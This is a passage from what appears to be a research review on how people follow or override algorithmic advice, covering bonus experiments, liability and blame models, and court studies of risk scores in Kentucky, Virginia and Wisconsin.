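For example, if $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.2, someone who would be right 85% of the time accepts any answer that is at least 75% likely to be right. Now let the firm pay a bonus $\theta$ for each problem he solves correctly himself. The condition becomes

$$P_{AI} \ge P_H + \frac{\theta P_H - \lambda}{\gamma+\beta},$$

and the bias disappears when $\theta = \lambda/P_H$. In the example, the right bonus is 0.25 for a problem he would solve 80% of the time and 0.5 for one he would solve 40% of the time. A uniform bonus is therefore too large for some problems and too small for others.

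To test this, the researchers gave 180 people on Prolific five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. Participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or opened a second screen to choose their own. One group earned 6p for each correct image. A second earned 3p for each correct image, plus 3p if they solved it themselves. A third earned 3p for each correct image, plus 6p if they solved it themselves and the AI's confidence was low. Participants in every group could earn at most £1.80.

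| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer directly | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Correct, all images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Correct, images where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Correct, images where the AI usually beats people | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
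| Images finished | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses sharply reduced direct acceptance, but much of that drop did not reflect less reliance on the AI. Some participants admitted choosing to "solve" images when they already agreed with the AI, just to collect the bonus. Under the uniform bonus, direct acceptance fell by 37.5 percentage points, while the share of final answers matching the AI's fell by less than 10. This holds whether the second row counts all images or only those that people chose to solve. Yin and colleagues' planted errors avoid this problem, because copying a planted error earns nothing.

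The effect on accuracy is much less certain than the published tests suggest. The paper reports that the targeted bonus raised accuracy by one point, or 0.09 standard deviations, with a t-statistic of 5.04. With 60 people in each group, a difference of that size would normally give a t-statistic of about 0.5, which is no evidence of an effect. The test seems to treat the weights given to participants as extra observations. By the same calculation, even the seven-point gain on images where people usually beat the AI could be due to chance. The fall in direct acceptance is so large that this problem doesn't affect it.

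The targeted bonus also slowed people down, partly because they found the task more mentally demanding. Multiplying accuracy by the number of images finished gives about 15.4 correct answers per person with the targeted bonus, 16.3 with no bonus and 17.0 with the uniform one. An employer who cares about output per hour would therefore rank the three schemes in the opposite order from one who cares only about accuracy.

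### Being seen to follow the algorithm

The jurors judged people more harshly for overriding an AI than for following it, but colleagues and employers may do the reverse. Almog's experiment with freelancers comes closest to testing this directly. The freelancers switched to the AI's answer less often when an evaluator could see how often they switched, but they did not become more selective about which recommendations they accepted.

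The instructions gave workers no official reason to hide their reliance on the AI, because every worker knew that the evaluator's job was to predict accuracy on the same task with the same AI. Almog argues that the effect would probably be larger in ordinary jobs, where nobody states so clearly what counts as good work.

A researcher could test whether unskilled workers were imitating skilled ones, as in Weitzner's model, by measuring each worker's accuracy without the AI and checking whether visibility mainly affects the least accurate. Almog found similar effects across demographic groups and levels of experience on the platform, but neither measures skill at recognising blurred images.

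Mock jurors consider one disaster and know that the AI's advice would have prevented it, whereas Almog's evaluators saw a worker's overall accuracy and how often the worker switched. A doctor might reasonably fear both kinds of observer, and so override the AI in routine cases to look competent but defer to it whenever a mistake could end in court.

### From mock trials to hospitals

The mock-juror experiments randomly varied what the doctor in the story did, so they show what causes observers to blame him. For $\Delta_{II}$ to affect treatment, real doctors must also expect that blame and care enough to act on it. Few patients harmed by a doctor's mistake take the case to a jury. If one harmful miss in 20 led to a jury trial, and jurors voted as they did in the follow-up study, reading scans twice would reduce a radiologist's expected loss from such a miss by only about 1% of what he would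 lose from a verdict against him. That could still matter if losing would end his career, or if he greatly overestimates the chance of a trial.

Doctors may also respond to liability without thinking about juries. Tacconelli and colleagues suggest that malpractice norms reach doctors through hospital policies, professional guidance and insurers. For example, a hospital that required a written explanation for every override would impose a flat penalty on overriding, which researchers could not measure by surveying jurors.

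Pay is harder to study in professional work. Many professionals earn a fixed salary, and a bonus for independent decisions can only be awarded if someone later establishes who was right. *When Thinking Pays Off* suggests medical diagnosis as a promising setting because hospitals record individual decisions and the outcomes often become known eventually. But a five-minute task with bonuses of a few pence can't show whether doctors would still respond to a bonus after a year, or whether they would learn to copy the AI in less obvious ways.

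A hospital could test the liability theory more directly by promising a random half of its radiologists that it would cover legal defense and damages for any override made in good faith. If fear of blame holds radiologists back, those given the promise should dismiss more of the AI's warnings than the others, especially when they are fairly sure but not certain that the scan is normal. Follow-up scans would show whether the extra overrides were right.

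## Evidence from courts and other places where algorithms advise

Courts have used risk scores for years, and changes in how they use them sometimes come close to an experiment. Unlike most laboratory decisions, the decisions in these field studies have real consequences. But court data are selectively labelled, and courts seldom change only one thing at a time. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews this research and concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. One of the larger effects comes from Kentucky, where the state told judges how to use a score they already had.

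### A recommendation that added no prediction

From March 2011 to June 2013, Kentucky's pretrial officers scored defendants with a fixed checklist, mostly about their criminal history. Up to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate risk, and 14 or more high risk. An officer described each case to a judge by phone, and the judge set bail within a few minutes. The officer could mention the risk level but not the points. In June 2011, a new law left the checklist unchanged but recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk.

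In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) uses this law to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a score. The recommendation follows automatically from the risk level, so a judge who already knows that a defendant's risk is moderate learns nothing more about him from the recommendation. If recommendations matter only for the predictions they convey, the law should have had no effect.

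In fact, judges became much more lenient. Release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points among low- and moderate-risk defendants, from a base of 31%, compared with the trend among high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation. The data cover about 131,000 cases. (The law also told police to stop making arrests for many minor offences, so Albright leaves those offences out.)

A second comparison is between defendants just below and just above the cutoff for high risk. After the law, those just below the cutoff were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail. They also had a milder label and fewer felony convictions, but both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points. Albright estimates the recommendation's effect as the difference between the two gaps, 6.2 points, on a base of 16%.

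The main weakness is that the law also required officers to tell judges the risk level, which had previously been optional, so it may have given some judges a prediction as well as a recommendation. To estimate how many, Albright looks at the cutoff between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation is the same on both sides. The label "low" made lenient bail 7.9 percentage points more likely before the law and 9.9 points more likely afterwards. If judges responded equally to the label whenever they heard it, they heard it in about 80% of cases before the law. Allowing for the other 20% puts the recommendation's effect between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase in lenient bail of 30–40%.

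That range treats the 80% as exact. If $\omega$ is the share of earlier cases in which judges heard the level, Albright's equations give a lower limit of

$$0.062 - \frac{1-\omega}{\omega}\times 0.065,$$

which falls to zero when $\omega$ is about 51%. There were less than three months of data from before the law, so $\omega$ could be well below 80%. More convincing evidence comes from people arrested for misdemeanours who scored zero points. A judge hardly needs a label to see that they are low risk, yet lenient bail for them still rose by about 15 points, from 66%.

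Albright also cites a study of sentencing guidelines by Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl, who looked at cases in which the recommended sentence had been miscalculated. Judges' sentences were still affected by these errors, whether the recommendation was too high or too low. David Hausman found that release rates at the US immigration agency ICE fell by half after the agency's algorithm stopped recommending release. But the algorithm's predictions changed at the same time, so the effect of the recommendations can't be separated from the effect of the predictions.

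### Did judges respond to blame?

Albright suggests that recommendations protect judges. If someone the judge released commits a crime, the judge can point out that the state advised the release. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, the judge instead suffers an extra loss when he overrides a recommendation and turns out to be wrong. The two accounts can predict the same choices. With losses of 1 for a needless detention and 3 for a bad release, the judge detains anyone whose risk of committing a crime is above 25%. That threshold rises to 40% if he loses an extra 1 for needlessly detaining someone the algorithm recommended releasing. It also rises to 40% if the recommendation halves his loss from a bad release, since $1/(1+1.5) = 0.4$.

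Protection seems the better explanation for Kentucky, because needless detentions are invisible and so carry little risk of blame.

The Kentucky results count against the theory that recommendations convey only predictions, but they don't show that blame explains the judges' decisions. Judges may have felt bound to respect the legislature's wishes, or they may have accepted its view of how much risk is tolerable. They also had to give a reason for departing from the recommendation, although a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. In a later summary, Albright says more broadly that recommendations change the downsides of certain decisions, which is consistent with these explanations.

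A better test would vary the blame for a bad release while keeping the algorithm fixed, and elections come close to doing this. According to *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, judges in competitive partisan elections are much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and their decisions return to normal shortly afterwards. The penalty model predicts this pattern if $\Delta_{II}$, the extra loss from a bad release against advice, rises with public attention. But judges would also detain more high-risk defendants if they became more afraid of all bad releases. To distinguish the two explanations, one would need to know whether judges also treated low-risk defendants more harshly. Pretrial misconduct changed little, which suggests that the extra adherence did little for public safety.

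Tennis shows the effect of visible mistakes more clearly, because cameras record where the ball landed. In 2006, top tournaments began to let players challenge line calls, with the Hawk-Eye ball-tracking system making the final decision in front of the crowd. *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compares umpires' calls before and after this change. Umpires made fewer mistakes overall, but they also called more balls in, with fewer wrong "out" calls and more wrong "in" calls.

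The researchers estimate that umpires came to care roughly twice as much about wrongly calling a ball out. An umpire who weighs the two errors equally calls a ball out when he thinks it is more than 50% likely to be out. If he gives twice as much weight to wrong "out" calls, that threshold rises to 67%. One possible reason for the change is that a wrong "out" call stops a rally that should have continued, which makes the correction more awkward.

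Evidence from Hawk-Eye in tennis suggests that the prospect of public correction can make people more careful and also change which error they prefer. It doesn't show how people respond to recommendations, because Hawk-Eye gave umpires no advice before they made a call. In bail, fear of correction would push judges towards detention, because only bad releases are visible, whereas both kinds of mistake are visible in tennis.

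### Judges with aims the score ignores

Virginia introduced risk assessment in felony sentencing with explicit instructions to use it to reduce the prison population. Megan Stevenson reported in *HDSI’s 5th Anniversary Keynote* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 2021) that judges responded to the scores by giving longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter ones to those with lower scores. These changes roughly cancelled out. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found no detectable fall in incarceration or gain in public safety, although it could have missed small effects.

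A 2019 version of Stevenson and Doleac's paper reported that judges systematically departed from the recommendations by being lenient towards young defendants. Young people are more likely to reoffend, but courts have long treated youth as a reason to blame someone less.

Leniency toward young defendants can look like poor prediction to anyone who measures only reoffending. Consider a judge who thinks releasing someone who reoffends is three times as harmful as needlessly imprisoning a 45-year-old, but only as harmful as needlessly imprisoning a 20-year-old. He will imprison the 45-year-old if the risk of reoffending is above 25%, and the 20-year-old if it is above 50%. He therefore imprisons a 45-year-old with a 30% risk and spares a 20-year-old with a 40% risk, even though he knows both risks exactly. Simulations by Stevenson and Doleac suggest that strict adherence to the algorithm would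 have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for the young. Whether the judges' departures from it were a failure depends on whether the designer would accept longer sentences for the young in exchange for less incarceration overall.

Tulane University (2024) publicised another study of Virginia's sentencing tool. Among offenders for whom the tool recommended an alternative to jail, about 14% reoffended when the judge agreed, compared with 25.71% when the judge jailed them anyway. These percentages alone can't establish whether the overrides were harmful or well informed. Jail may have made offenders more likely to reoffend. But judges may also have jailed the people who seemed most dangerous in court, in which case the higher rate would suggest that their overrides reflected private information.

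More lenient decisions don't always mean fewer people in jail. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) concluded that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration, and that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the tools. The result on incarceration may be compatible with the large effect on bail that Albright found, because some of the defendants Kentucky newly released without payment would have paid bail and gone free anyway.

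### Comparing judges with the algorithm at the same release rate

To test whether overrides improve decisions, a researcher must separate judges who predict badly from judges who simply use a different threshold, and must also deal with selective labels. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) attempts both with data on 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city.

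The judges there receive a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest. The algorithm recommends detention for anyone with a 6 on the new-arrest score. From 2016 to 2020, judges detained 12% of the defendants the algorithm recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who releases 80% of defendants, the benchmark is the rate of misconduct (missing court or being arrested again) that would result from releasing the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does will match this benchmark, however strict the judge is, and can beat it only by ranking them better.

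The benchmark includes some defendants whom judges detained, so their outcomes are missing. Angelova and colleagues estimate its misconduct rate in three steps:

1. They take all defendants at or below a particular risk score.
2. For each judge, they plot the share of this group he released against the misconduct rate among those he released.
3. They fit a line through the judges and extend it to a release rate of 100%.

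Which judge hears a case depends mostly on the shift, so judges on the same shift see similar defendants. A judge who released every defendant in the group would reveal its true misconduct rate, which the line estimates.

The algorithm recommends release for 84.5% of defendants, and the estimated misconduct rate for this group is 13.8%. Among defendants released by judges, the misconduct rate is on average 2.4 points higher than the algorithm's at the same release rate. For a judge who releases 845 out of 1,000 defendants, that means about 20 more cases of misconduct. After adjusting for chance variation, Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges do worse than the algorithm (standard error 6 points) and 69% do worse than someone choosing at random (standard error 14 points). The version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 has the same 90% figure.

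The claim about random choice is hard to accept. The straight line implies a misconduct rate of 14.7% for all defendants, which is lower than the 15.9% among those released. Since judges released 83%, only about 9% of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released. When Angelova and colleagues fit a curve instead, the overall rate is 13.5%, which implies a rate of about 2% for detained defendants. Both rates for detained defendants seem low, because this group had more previous arrests and higher risk scores on average. The 14.7% estimate has a standard error of one percentage point, so judges may well have done somewhat better than chance.

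The comparison with the algorithm is more secure. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm when the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for the best and worst possible outcomes among the remaining defendants. The share was 91% when the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its harm to society, and at least 74% in every subgroup of defendants by race, age, education or seriousness of the charge. These checks make it less likely that the judges were simply pursuing other aims, as in Virginia.

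Fear of blame alone can't produce this result. In the penalty model, a judge who understands the evidence passes up some good overrides but never makes a bad one. Most judges in this city therefore seem to have misread the evidence or given weight to things that don't predict misconduct.

Overrides have also done poorly in some other professions. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li, which found that hiring managers who more often overrode a job test ended up with worse employees. Another study they cite found that measurable differences between patients did not justify most departures from medical guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. A third found that doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medicines less often than other patients, perhaps because they know more.

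### Testing overrides for private information

A person can know something useful and still make worse decisions than an algorithm. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Raghavan, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposes a test for whether the person has such knowledge. Let $X$ be all the algorithm's inputs, $D$ the person's decision and $Y$ the outcome. If the person knows nothing useful beyond $X$, then $D$ and $Y$ are independent given $X$, which means that among cases with the same inputs, the person's decisions don't help to predict the outcome.

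Suppose a doctor sees ten pairs of patients. The two patients in each pair have identical records, but she admits one and sends the other home, and exactly one of them turns out to need treatment. If she had no information beyond the record, she would admit the right patient in about five pairs, and her chance of getting at least nine right would be $11/1024$, or about 1%. So if she gets nine right, she very probably noticed something that the record omits.

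The general version of the test repeatedly swaps the two decisions in each pair at random and counts how often the shuffled decisions fit the outcomes as well as the real ones. When no two records are identical, researchers have to pair similar ones. The test is then less reliable, because the person may be responding to a small difference between the records that the algorithm could also use.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors' decisions about whom to admit contained information that a standard screening score lacked, although the score was arguably more accurate than the doctors. A hospital that replaced the doctors with the score would lose that information, and might do better to find out what the doctors notice and add it to the score. In a later paper, *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024), Alur, Raghavan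 and Shah look for groups of cases that an algorithm cannot tell apart and ask whether human judgement helps within each group. In a task with chest X-rays, human judgement could improve the predictions for nearly 30% of patients.

The pair test doesn't work directly for bail because if a judge releases one of two similar defendants and detains the other, only the released defendant has an outcome. Angelova and colleagues instead train an algorithm to imitate judges' decisions using only the facts that go into the risk scores. They then compare the more skilled and less skilled judges with their respective imitations at the same release rates. Judges with useful private information should have lower misconduct rates than their imitation. The more skilled judges do, while the less skilled judges have higher rates than their imitation. Whatever else the less skilled judges considered seems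 to have made their decisions worse.

### What the better judges seem to know

The more and less skilled judges override the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants with similar scores and records, so an employer could not identify the skilled judges from adherence rates alone. Experience, party and legal training don't predict whether a judge is more skilled, although former police officers are less likely to be.

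The groups differ more in the conditions they attach to release. The table compares them for defendants with the same risk score.

| Condition | How much more often skilled judges impose it | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision before trial | 12.8 points | 5.8 |
| Drug or alcohol conditions | 9.3 points | 3.2 |
| No contact with the victim | 7.2 points | 2.5 |
| Money bail | −9.9 points | 5.0 |

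In a survey of 28 of the judges, the skilled ones gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less weight to race. They may be using facts about defendants' needs that the algorithm doesn't have. But treatment and supervision may also change how defendants behave, in which case some of these judges' advantage comes from what they do for the people they release rather than from knowing whom to release.

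The data are too noisy to identify the 10% of judges who beat the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues call a judge skilled if the probability that he does worse than the algorithm is below 90%, so the skilled group may include several judges who do worse.

The less skilled judges also react more to alarming events. Sometimes a judge hears the case of someone arrested for a very serious violent crime while on pretrial release, usually granted by a different judge. Over the next four shifts, less skilled judges' release rate for other defendants falls by 5.6 percentage points, while skilled judges' rate hardly changes. The drop is concentrated among non-white defendants, and the misconduct rate among released defendants stays about the same.

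Angelova and colleagues regard this as an overreaction to a vivid but uninformative event. Albright points out that blame could also explain it, since a shocking crime makes the public watch lenient judges more closely. The quick return to normal fits both explanations, because both the memory of the crime and the news coverage of it fade.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the cases in which a judge would see an algorithm's advice. The algorithm, the Public Safety Assessment, uses age and eight or nine facts about criminal history to score the risks of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a violent one. A formula then recommends either cash bail or a signature bond, which releases the defendant without a deposit. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analyse interim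 data on 1,891 cases.

The percentages below are new calculations from their counts. The researchers knew what the algorithm would recommend even when the judge didn't see it.

| | Advice hidden | Advice shown |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail when the algorithm recommended it | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Cash bail when the algorithm recommended a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
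| Cash bail in all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The advice changed who had to post cash bail but hardly changed how many did. If the judge had feared only releasing someone against the advice and having it turn out badly, he or she would have followed the advice more often mainly when it recommended cash bail, which would have raised the number. The judge may instead have learned something from the algorithm, or been somewhat reluctant to contradict it whether or not it recommended cash bail.

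Random assignment also gives a neat way around the missing outcomes. The share of defendants who would behave well on a signature bond should be the same in both groups. If the advice leads to 20 more successful releases per 1,000 cases, it must therefore also lead to 20 fewer needless demands for cash bail. Let $G$ be the share of cases with a signature bond and no misconduct, and $B$ the share with a signature bond and misconduct. The advice changes the expected loss by

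$$c_{II}\,(B_{\text{shown}} - B_{\text{hidden}}) - c_I\,(G_{\text{shown}} - G_{\text{hidden}}).$$

Every term is observable, even though nobody can calculate the total loss in either group.

Ben-Michael and colleagues find that the advice did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. When they weigh both kinds of error equally, his error rate is essentially the same with and without it. The judge disagreed with the algorithm in about a quarter of the cases where he saw its recommendation, so the trial is better evidence about advice that people can easily ignore than about advice they feel bound to follow.

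They also estimate how the algorithm would have done by itself. No group in the trial left decisions to the algorithm, but the researchers have most of the outcomes they need. When the algorithm recommended cash bail and the judge gave a signature bond, they saw what happened. When both chose cash bail, the outcome doesn't affect the comparison. The uncertainty comes only from the 159 cases in which the judge imposed cash bail against the algorithm's recommendation, so they can put fairly narrow limits on the difference.

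The algorithm alone would have made significantly more errors than the judge about missed court dates and violent crime, mainly because it recommended cash bail for people who would have behaved well. Replacing the judge with a large language model of the time would also have made decisions worse.

### Why the Wisconsin judge did better than the algorithm

This need not contradict the finding that most judges do worse than an algorithm, because the two studies use different benchmarks. Angelova and colleagues adjust the algorithm to each judge's release rate. Ben-Michael and colleagues use the Wisconsin recommendations unadjusted, and 36% of these are for cash bail, compared with 25% of the judge's decisions.

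Someone who weighs both errors equally should demand cash bail only when a defendant's risk exceeds 50%, and probably few defendants are that risky. A strict algorithm will do badly by this standard even if it ranks defendants well. If a bad release counted as much as three needless demands for cash bail, the algorithm might look better. The result shows that the Wisconsin recommendations were too harsh for someone who weighs the errors equally, but not that the judge was better at telling defendants apart. He may also have been unusually skilled, like the minority of judges who beat the algorithm in the mid-Atlantic city.

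Both studies also simplify what a correct decision is. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of the Wisconsin trial, separates defendants who would offend only if treated leniently from those who would offend either way. Cash bail does not prevent the offense in the second group, but Ben-Michael and colleagues count it as correct for both groups. They acknowledge this limitation and explain that removing it would require stronger assumptions.

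Another problem is that the judge alternated between cases with and without the advice, so he may have applied what he learned from the algorithm to cases where he couldn't see it. Suppose a judge who has never used an algorithm is right 70% of the time. After some months with one, he is right 76% of the time when he sees its advice and 74% when he doesn't. A trial that randomises individual cases would then find a benefit of about two percentage points, although introducing the algorithm raised his accuracy in cases with advice by six. If he had instead come to depend on the advice and did worse without it than before, the trial would exaggerate the benefit.

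Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, show that trials that randomise cases are biased when decision-makers' behaviour changes with experience. An earlier test on Wisconsin cases found no sign that advice in one case affected decisions in later ones, but Wang and Baiocchi note that the test may have had too little data to detect an effect. They recommend randomising decision-makers instead. Some would always have the algorithm, some never would, and others would gain or lose it at different times. Researchers could then measure the effects of first seeing advice, getting used to it and losing it.

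That design needs many decision-makers, who may be easier to find in a hospital system than in a county court. Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, 149 were in medicine, and only 51 of the 274 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they use an algorithm.
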